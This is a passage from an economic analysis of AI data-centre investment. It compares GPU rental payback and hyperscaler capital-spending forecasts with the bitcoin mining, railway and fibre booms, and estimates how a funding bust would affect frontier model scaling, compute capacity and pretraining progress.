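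The last two rows show nearly the same income but very different investments. If rents fall by 30 per cent a year, a rack on the short-term market has to earn 41 per cent of its cost in the first year, so 32 per cent isn't enough. A rack on a five-year contract at a fixed rent needs to earn only 24 per cent, so its owner does well as long as the customer keeps paying.

By late November 2026 a B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, which brings the payback period down to nine months, or about a year if the rack costs $6 million, as Jensen Huang's figure of $50 million per megawatt implies. The original estimate therefore looks about right again, but the calculated payback period rose from eight months to twenty-five and fell back within about a year. Mining buyers used the same kind of calculation, and it was least reliable when revenue was changing fastest.

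Rents could fall a long way from November's level before the $6 million rack earned too little. If they fell by 30 per cent a year while the rack waited two years for a power connection, it would start out earning 46 per cent of its cost a year, slightly more than the 41 per cent it needs. After a three-year wait it would start at 31 per cent, below what it needs.

The revenue of the big cloud companies also makes a one-year payback look optimistic for the industry. Carpinelli and colleagues report that the three largest clouds took in about $350 billion over four quarters, including all their ordinary business. Even 30 per cent growth would add only about $105 billion a year. A group of large technology companies that includes these three spent more than $275 billion on capital in the first nine months of 2025. Some of that money went into buildings that hadn't opened, and some into computing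 that the companies use themselves, so the gap doesn't disprove the estimate for a single rack, but it suggests that the average investment takes more than a year to pay back.

Carpinelli and colleagues argue that short payback periods make up for short chip lives. That argument is sound if rents stay near the advertised level. They also warn that companies will have to keep replacing chips, which will hold down free cash flow even if every chip is profitable. They point out that building too little is also risky, since a developer without enough computing may lose customers to rivals.

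### How accurate were earlier forecasts of capital spending?

Analysts have underestimated the spending every year. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of about 20 per cent. In December 2025 the consensus for 2026 was $527 billion. The outcomes in the table come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which starts from $154 billion in 2023.

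| Year | Growth that analysts expected | Growth that followed | Spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | about 20% | 56% | $241 billion |
| 2025 | about 20% | 73% | $416 billion |
| 2026 | about 27% | 87% | $777 billion |

The 2026 outcome depends partly on what companies plan to spend in December. Older forecasts were further off. In *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion*, Kindig (2026) calculates that by August companies planned to spend over 150 per cent more in 2026 than analysts had first estimated. iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* reports that analysts have raised their estimate of Alphabet's spending in fiscal 2027 from $82 billion to $301 billion.

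Forecasts improved once companies announced their own plans. The consensus rose to $667 billion after the results season early in 2026 (Finviz, *AI Overdrive*). Chalfin and Pugh (2026), in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*, used the same announcements that February to reach about $750 billion, within 4 per cent of Vanguard's figure. Goldman Sachs had suggested in December, fairly accurately, that the consensus might be up to $200 billion too low. In January its analysts also predicted that AI spending would beat the consensus but that its growth would start to slow, according to Fortune (2026). Spending did beat the consensus, but its growth sped up.

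Three underestimates during one boom are weak evidence about the next year, so they do not justify adding half to every new forecast. That correction would fail badly at a turning point, when forecasts may already be too high. In 2022, after income fell and financing became scarce, the seven listed miners with published goals reached only 56 per cent of the hash rate they had planned.

Underestimating spending also means underestimating competition. An investor who valued a chip in early 2025 using the consensus spending forecast would have expected far too little new capacity over the next two years. The same mistake cost mining investors a lot of money, but the AI investor avoided such losses because demand also grew much faster than expected. Some of the extra spending went to higher prices for memory and servers rather than more computing, so total capacity grew less than the dollar figures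 suggest.

### What do the forecasts to 2030 imply?

Most of the current forecasts come from banks. investingLive (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate for four companies, and S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives the consensus for five. Two other forecasts stop at 2027. The research firm TrendForce made one, reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, and Morgan Stanley made the other, reported in Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026).

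| Issuer | Date | Who spends | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McKinsey | 2025 | everyone who builds data centres | $7 trillion over five years |
| Goldman Sachs Global Institute | May 2026 | the whole AI industry | $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031 |
| Goldman Sachs | June 2026 | four companies | over $5 trillion by the end of the decade |
| Analysts' consensus | September 2026 | five companies | $5.3 trillion more by 2030 |
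| TrendForce | October 2026 | nine companies, four of them Chinese | over $1.5 trillion in 2027 |
| Morgan Stanley | November 2026 | eight companies | about $1.6 trillion in 2027 |

The forecasts cover different companies and types of spending, so they agree less than their similar totals suggest. Banks arrange loans and share sales for data-centre builders, and McKinsey advises those builders, so both have a commercial interest in a long boom. Even so, their forecasts have been too low so far.

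Lee and Greenbaum present the $7.6 trillion as a scenario, not a prediction. They start from analysts' estimates of Nvidia's sales, assume that Nvidia receives 75 per cent of all spending on AI computing, and add the buildings and power the chips would need. Customers' demand enters the calculation only through the estimates of Nvidia's sales. In their model, shorter chip lives increase spending because owners have to replace chips more often. In the revenue test, shorter lives also make each chip less profitable, so owners might buy fewer. A forecaster who considers only the replacements could predict a larger boom from evidence that chips make poor investments.

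In Vanguard's year-by-year consensus, annual spending stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion from 2027 to 2030, which means analysts expect almost no growth after 2027. They also expected growth to slow sharply during 2026, so the flat forecast may be little more than caution about distant years.

To apply the revenue test to those plans, suppose two-thirds of all spending from 2025 onwards goes into chips that last six years, the rest goes into assets that last 20, and investors want 10 per cent a year on the capital not yet written off. By 2030 the companies would need about $1.2 trillion of revenue a year, before running costs. If three-quarters of the spending is for AI, the share that St. Amant and colleagues cite for 2026, the companies would need about $900 billion a year to cover that part. This is roughly two and a half times the three largest cloud businesses' revenue from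 all customers in the year to September 2025. Part of the return may come as higher advertising income or lower costs, so AI sales alone needn't reach this level.

### Are railways and fibre better comparisons?

People wanted more railway and telecoms services as these became cheaper and better, which is also true of AI computing but not of mining. British railway shares lost more than half their value in the late 1840s, but companies completed many of the lines, and passengers used them for generations. Wang and Chen conclude that infrastructure can benefit society even when investors pay too much for it.

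The telecoms boom of the late 1990s shows how a forecast of use can go wrong. Executives at the network company WorldCom said internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or about twelvefold growth a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that it was roughly doubling every year. Builders laid far more fibre than customers needed, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. AI forecasters could make a similar mistake if they used one fast-growing marketplace, such as OpenRouter, to measure the whole industry.

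Demand for fibre eventually caught up, and the cables were still usable when it did. If demand for AI computing arrives four years late, an AI chip will have missed most of the income it could have earned, and newer chips can do the work more cheaply. Railways and fibre are therefore the better guide to what happens to buildings and grid connections, while mining is the better guide to what happens to the chips, which account for most of the investment.

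The telecoms companies also borrowed heavily. The consulting firm RSM says that technology companies are paying for the AI build-out mainly with their own cash, according to 商傳媒's *超大規模雲端商拚AI基建 2026年資本支出估破6000億美元* (2026). S&P Global likewise finds that the build-out doesn't yet rely on the kind of financing that made the dot-com boom fragile. But the difference is shrinking. Finviz reports that early in 2026 analysts expected the hyperscalers to put about 92 per cent of their cash from operations into capital spending, a higher share than in the dot-com boom. By the third quarter most hyperscalers were spending more cash than they brought in.

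AI spending has reached the size of some earlier booms relative to the economy. In December 2025 Goldman Sachs calculated that hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the telecoms peak, and they have passed that. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) uses a narrower measure, which excludes spending abroad and spending unrelated to AI. It puts AI investment at 1.8 per cent of American GDP in 2026 and 2.8 per cent in 2028, compared with peaks of 2 to 5 per cent in earlier technology booms. The comparison shows that an economy can pay for such a boom, but many investors in the earlier ones lost money.

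Forecasters who compare AI investment only with railways, fibre and mining have selected booms that ended badly. Wang and Chen's list also includes cloud computing, where heavy spending led to durable profits. They cite research by Greenwood and others, which found that sharp rises in an industry's share prices make a crash more likely but don't reliably predict low average returns. The mining record is a stronger reason to widen the range of forecast outcomes, especially on the downside, than to lower the average.

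### Which warning signs came in time?

People can test the signs they now watch in AI against the mining record. A useful sign would have given buyers warning by January 2022, when new machines still cost $101 per TH/s.

| Sign | What mining buyers could see | Did it warn in time? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income compared with the cost of new machines | a payback period of about 500 days | No, it looked healthy |
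| Forward prices | none for hash rate until late 2022 | No |
| Machine prices | 15% below their May 2021 peak | Only weakly |
| Order backlogs | seven miners planning to reach nearly half the network's size | Yes, but the plans were too large |
| Debt | loans secured on machines | Not about timing, but it showed who was in danger |

High mining income was misleading because it attracted the machines that later reduced it. Goldman Sachs predicts AI capital spending using indicators that include chip rents, memory prices and imports of chip-making equipment. In August 2026 all of its indicators were near the top of their range since 2022, which the bank called good news for spending. It was probably right, but the indicators don't show whether that spending will be profitable. High hashprices in 2021 also predicted more spending, and the machines people bought then did badly.

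Forecasters should also check which rents they use. EconoTimes reported an advertised H100 price for mid-October 2026 that was well above the price in actual deals and came from only 36 listings. In late November, The Information reported unsold servers while monthly average rents were still rising, so unsold stock may give an earlier warning than average rents.

Since miners began trading hashprice contracts, forward prices have predicted the number of machines well but the coin price badly. Long AI contracts may likewise reveal more about how much capacity people expect than about a sudden loss of demand. The slower rise in long B200 contracts that TMTPost reported is a signal about expected capacity.

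Mining machine prices mostly fell together with mining income, so they gave little early warning. They slipped between May 2021 and January 2022, while bitcoin's price reached a record, but Chinese miners were selling machines after China banned mining, and a buyer could easily have attributed the fall to those sales. Used AI chips are sold too rarely for their prices to help forecasters much yet.

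Order backlogs gave the best warning, because they showed competitors' plans before those plans affected anyone's income. Forecasters need to discount them, since the seven miners fell far short of their goals. AI backlogs may need a larger discount, because customers may order twice during a shortage, as Wang and Chen warn, and many announced sites have no power yet. Counting only sites that have both a grid connection and chips on order would avoid most of this exaggeration, though it would miss capacity planned for later years.

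S&P Global considers the move from cash to debt financing the main risk, particularly if it happens before the investments have proved profitable. It says a boom ends when the next investment no longer earns more than it costs to finance. The mining record supports the concern about debt, but mining companies' debts in 2021 were better at indicating which companies would fail than when income would drop.

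Forecasters of AI investment can also compare the rent on a new five-year contract with the cost of building the capacity, which requires no guess about future rents. Miners had no contracts that long. A builder who wants a return of 10 per cent a year needs rent, after running costs, of about 24 per cent of the building cost each year, or a little less because the building will outlast the contract. Cape Fear Advisors put the building cost at roughly $43 million to $57 million per megawatt. At $50 million, and with the running costs that Carpinelli and colleagues estimate, Nvidia's contract with IREN leaves about 34 per cent, Nscale's average leaves 24 per cent and Microsoft's contract with IREN leaves 16 per cent. If new contracts left much less than builders needed while orders for chips kept growing, builders would be relying on something other than the income their customers had promised.

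## Would poor returns stop frontier AI scaling?

Poor returns would probably slow frontier scaling well before they stopped it. The computing power used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. If developers stopped increasing their spending, better chips would still raise that computing power by about 50 per cent a year. A fall in the price of renting chips could even help some developers by making computing cheaper for them, although the chips' owners would lose money. Losing outside funding for several years would threaten scaling much more.

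### Why did hash rate keep growing while miners lost money?

Hash rate kept rising through the busts of 2014 and 2022 because miners had already ordered the machines, and most machines still earned more than the cost of their electricity, even if their first owner had gone bankrupt. New hash rate also became much cheaper, with a dollar buying nearly seven times as much in December 2022 as in January.

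These conditions had mostly disappeared by late 2025. Miners probably had few large orders outstanding, they spent most of their revenue on electricity, and AI companies would pay far more for the same grid connections. The hash rate therefore fell by about a fifth in under eight months, although it had recovered most of that loss by October 2026.

An AI bust would probably look more like 2022, because AI chips earn so much more than they cost to run that their owners would keep using them. Many orders would also go ahead. *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. A fall in chip rents in late 2027 would come too late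 to prevent most of that growth.

But hash rate measures the combined computing power of all miners, while frontier scaling depends on how much computing one developer can put into one model. If owners rented their chips out for other work, the largest training runs could shrink even as the world kept adding chips.

### How much of the growth comes from spending?

Training computing power for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of four to six. Its statistics also show the cost of training rising 3.5-fold a year and the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips improving 1.49-fold a year since 2023. These figures fit together:

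growth in computing power = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

The close match is partly luck, because the estimates cover different periods and developers can also get more out of the same chips by training for longer. Measured in logarithms, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth. The same equation shows what would remain if spending changed:

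| Spending on training | Computing power after one year | After three years | Time to grow tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grows 3.5-fold a year | 5.2 times | 142 times | 17 months |
| Doubles every year | 3.0 times | 26 times | 25 months |
| Stays flat | 1.5 times | 3.3 times | 5.8 years |
| Halves once, then stays flat | 0.75 times | 1.7 times | 7.5 years |
| Halves every year | 0.75 times | 0.4 times | never |

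If spending stayed flat for three years, compute would grow only as much as it does in about nine months on the current trend. A developer that halved its spending once would need 21 months to return to its earlier level of compute. In Bertucci and colleagues' model of mining, computing power also grows slowly when the coin price is constant.

A bust would also change the price of chips. Epoch AI's measure uses the prices buyers pay, which include Nvidia's very large profit. Nvidia could halve its prices and still make money on each chip, and half the budget would then buy as many chips as before. A price cut would help only once, and Nvidia might then spend less on developing the next generation. The effect of two years of flat spending would also depend on when they fell, because performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips took over.

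The cost trend is the least certain number in the calculation. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, puts the most expensive known run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. That is only about a doubling each year, which would mean threefold growth in computing power instead of fivefold.

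In mid-2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's database was still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 after using about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. If the fivefold annual growth had continued, someone would have used five times as much a year later. Developers publish very little about their recent runs, so a run that large may have gone undisclosed. Otherwise, growth had already slowed while money was plentiful.

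### Would the world's computing capacity keep growing?

When spending falls, total computing capacity responds much more slowly than a single developer's budget, because the old chips stay in use. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has since slowed to 2.6-fold over one recent year, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. At that rate, chips less than a year old supply about 60 per cent of all capacity.

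Call today's capacity 100, of which buyers added 60 in the past year. If they spend the same amount again and each dollar buys 49 per cent more, they will add 89 next year. The table continues the calculation, assuming that nobody retires any chips:

| Spending on chips | Capacity after one year | After two years | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays flat | 189 | 323 | 521 |
| Halves once, then stays flat | 145 | 211 | 311 |
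| Stops | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The world would therefore have three times as much AI computing three years after buyers halved their spending, much as the hash rate kept rising through 2022. This would hurt chip owners, because the customers whose lower spending had helped cause the bust would have far more capacity to choose from.

The supply of chips also limits scaling, whatever the returns. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and capacity grows 2.6-fold, the run's share of the world's chips nearly doubles each year. A run that used 1 per cent of them today would need all of them in about seven years. Growth in training would have to slow before then, even if investors were willing to keep funding it indefinitely. In a bust, however, a developer with money could increase its share by taking chips that nobody else wanted, and so keep scaling for a while after construction had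 slowed.

### What would a bust do to a frontier developer?

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth at fourfold a year, and at threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue was running at a little over $25 billion a year in April. At that level, the company would need about $15 billion a year from elsewhere for computing alone. Revenue has probably risen a lot since then, but a company whose computing bill quadruples every year needs either revenue that grows as fast or investors who will cover the difference.

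Nobody has yet seen a frontier developer go through a severe funding shortage, so we have to estimate the effects by reasoning about budgets. Suppose investors withdraw and a developer has to halve its computing. It could still do its largest training run, because final runs use only a small share of research computing. The cuts would then fall on the experiments that developers use to learn how to improve the next model.

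A developer short of money might also cut training to keep serving its customers, who bring in money immediately. If serving them had taken half of its computing (an invented share) and it kept them all, halving the total would leave nothing for training or research. More efficient serving would free some computing. Li finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when raw computing grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing did about 1.8 times as much of this work. With that improvement, customers would need 28 per cent of the original computing instead of 50, leaving 22 per cent for everything else. Part of the gain probably comes from newer chips, though, which the developer might not be able to get.

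Smaller models would free up much more. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A developer could therefore serve a model as good as last year's very cheaply. But customers who can switch easily have moved to better models within months, so this would work only if rivals were short of money too.

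A fall in chip rents would help any developer that rents on short terms. If its budget and the rent both fall by half, it can train as much as before, and the owners of the chips bear the loss. No miner was in this position, since miners owned or hosted the machines that produced their income. But most large clusters are on leases of four or five years, and a tenant on an old lease keeps paying the old rent. Lower rents would therefore mainly help developers with cash and expiring leases, along with new companies that signed no leases during the boom.

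A merger of two equal developers would double the computing power available for one training run, a one-time gain equal to about five months of growth at the recent rate. The merged company could afford larger runs than either developer could alone, but it would have less reason to pay for them because it would have one fewer rival pushing it to release better models. If the buyer were Alphabet or Meta, advertising revenue could fund further scaling for years, though its shareholders might object.

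Governments could also replace lost investment. Covering half of Anthropic's current computing budget would cost around $20 billion a year, a small amount compared with the roughly $7 trillion the US federal government spends. Mining doesn't show whether a government would do this, because hash rate had no obvious military value and China, the largest mining country, banned the industry. A state might also prefer to buy a failed developer's computing for its own projects, which would keep the chips in use but might not produce a larger model.

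### Could the technical returns run out first?

Investors could lose interest if larger models stop getting much better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, says progress could plausibly slow or level off before 2030, for example because developers run short of data or energy. It says progress could just as plausibly continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically, and it describes the announced data centres as a bet that computing power will stay important.

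Researchers have long known that extra computing brings smaller and smaller gains in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They measure progress by the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts, and a common formula for it is

loss = L₀ + k ÷ C^α

Here C is the computing power used in training, L₀ is a floor that the loss can't fall below however much computing is used, and k and α are constants. If α is 0.05, close to some early estimates, using ten times as much computing removes about 11 per cent of the loss above the floor. A developer gets that improvement every 17 months at the recent pace, but would need almost six years with flat spending. Poor financial returns would then make technical progress look worse too, which would make it even harder to raise money. But a small fall in loss may be worth a great deal to customers, so a developer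 can't use the formula alone to decide when to stop.

OpenAI's own results show little sign so far that its models' improvement is levelling off. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's private code. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half scores 0.69, and a perfect model scores zero.

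METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The typical correct token became about 2 per cent more likely each year in the first period and 17 per cent more likely each year in the second. The formula above predicts that the decline in loss would slow unless computing had grown much faster.

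### Do the loss data mean that developers need less money?

OpenAI plotted loss against dates, so we can't tell how much of the faster fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help separate the two. Only the gains from better methods would reduce the need for capital.

One possible explanation for the rapid fall is earlier spending. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In this account, solving the problem let OpenAI apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power that it had been unable to put into pretraining. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, in similar terms. If gw is right, the rapid fall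 is partly catching up and should slow down. Chips bought in one year could also produce better models two years later, so a developer could keep improving its models for some time after its funding ran out.

The measurements have weaknesses too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison. But that change can't easily explain a break in 2026. Kaplan has since published a curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and the loss falls there too.

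The years before the break may be more informative about money. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the later model was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

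Progress had sped up during this period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four capability measures improved two to three times as fast for models trained to reason at length as for earlier ones. Those three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

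A developer can make much better models without improving its pretraining, but it may still have to spend heavily on computing. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning both use a lot of computing, and Anthropic's yearly spending on computing rose about 90-fold between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. To settle the question, a frontier developer would have to hold its computing budget level for several years while trying to keep improving its models, and none has done this.

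The nearest thing is a test on very small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using the best public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. By the end of that period, better data had reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance 12-fold, and better model designs had reduced it another 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved by about 1.9 times a year. Adding this to the earlier equation for a developer with flat spending gives

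1 × 1.49 × 1.9 ≈ 2.8

Each year, the developer's training would be as productive as if it had used the previous year's methods with 2.8 times the computing. Even if it halved its spending one year, the multiple would be 1.4, so it could still train a slightly better model than the year before.

This is encouraging for developers, but Patel and Han's largest models used about 50 million times less computing than Grok 4. Better data may also be expensive to collect or produce. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many improved methods help only a little in small runs and much more in large ones. If runs stop growing, developers lose the part of the gain that comes from applying those methods at larger scale. Davidson suspects the effect is small over the few months between a company's own measurements, but a funding shortage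 could last for years.

Developers may also come to need less computing if training methods improve. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of such advances as early as 2027. Each dollar spent on training would then achieve more, but that could just as easily persuade developers and their investors to spend more.

### What would show which way things are going?

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* tracks the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing this by the 1.49-fold annual improvement in computing power per dollar implies that spending has grown about 70 per cent a year, close to the growth in hyperscalers' capital spending. This series is a better guide to scaling than training runs, which developers often keep secret, and it gives a rough way to tell three possible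 futures apart.

| Scenario | What happens to money | Observation that would mark it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling outlasts the losses | Chip owners earn poor returns, but large companies keep increasing their spending | Rents fall below what new chips need to earn, while computing power sold still at least doubles each year |
| Scaling slows | Spending levels off | Computing power sold grows by about 50 per cent a year, while new models keep improving |
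| Scaling stops | Spending falls by half or more and doesn't recover | Computing power sold falls for a full year, and developers give up chips that nobody else will rent at a rent that pays for more than running them |

The first scenario resembles mining in 2022 and could last as long as the largest companies remain profitable and willing to wait for returns. It needs only a few buyers, since Alphabet or Meta could keep building larger models after the neoclouds had run out of credit. The equation predicts the second scenario for a long period of caution, during which models could improve quite quickly if Patel and Han's rate of progress holds at the frontier. In the third, a single halving followed by a recovery would delay the largest training runs by a few years. Repeated cuts would stop those runs from growing, although companies would keep using their existing chips to serve customers.

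November 2026 looks like none of these scenarios, because rents were high and sales of computing power were still growing quickly. Anthropic's decision to hand back 50,000 H200s doesn't suggest the third scenario either, as long as SpaceX finds new tenants at close to the $5 an hour it is asking.

If developers agreed to pause scaling, the pause could be mistaken for a shortage of money. Pachocki has proposed that they each stop at common limits, based partly on loss, until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan has objected that loss doesn't measure reinforcement learning, so developers would have a reason to put more into that instead. Spending on computing could therefore help distinguish the two cases. Under an agreement, loss could level off while spending kept rising. In a funding shortage, spending would fall first, and loss might keep improving for a year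 or two on chips that developers already had.
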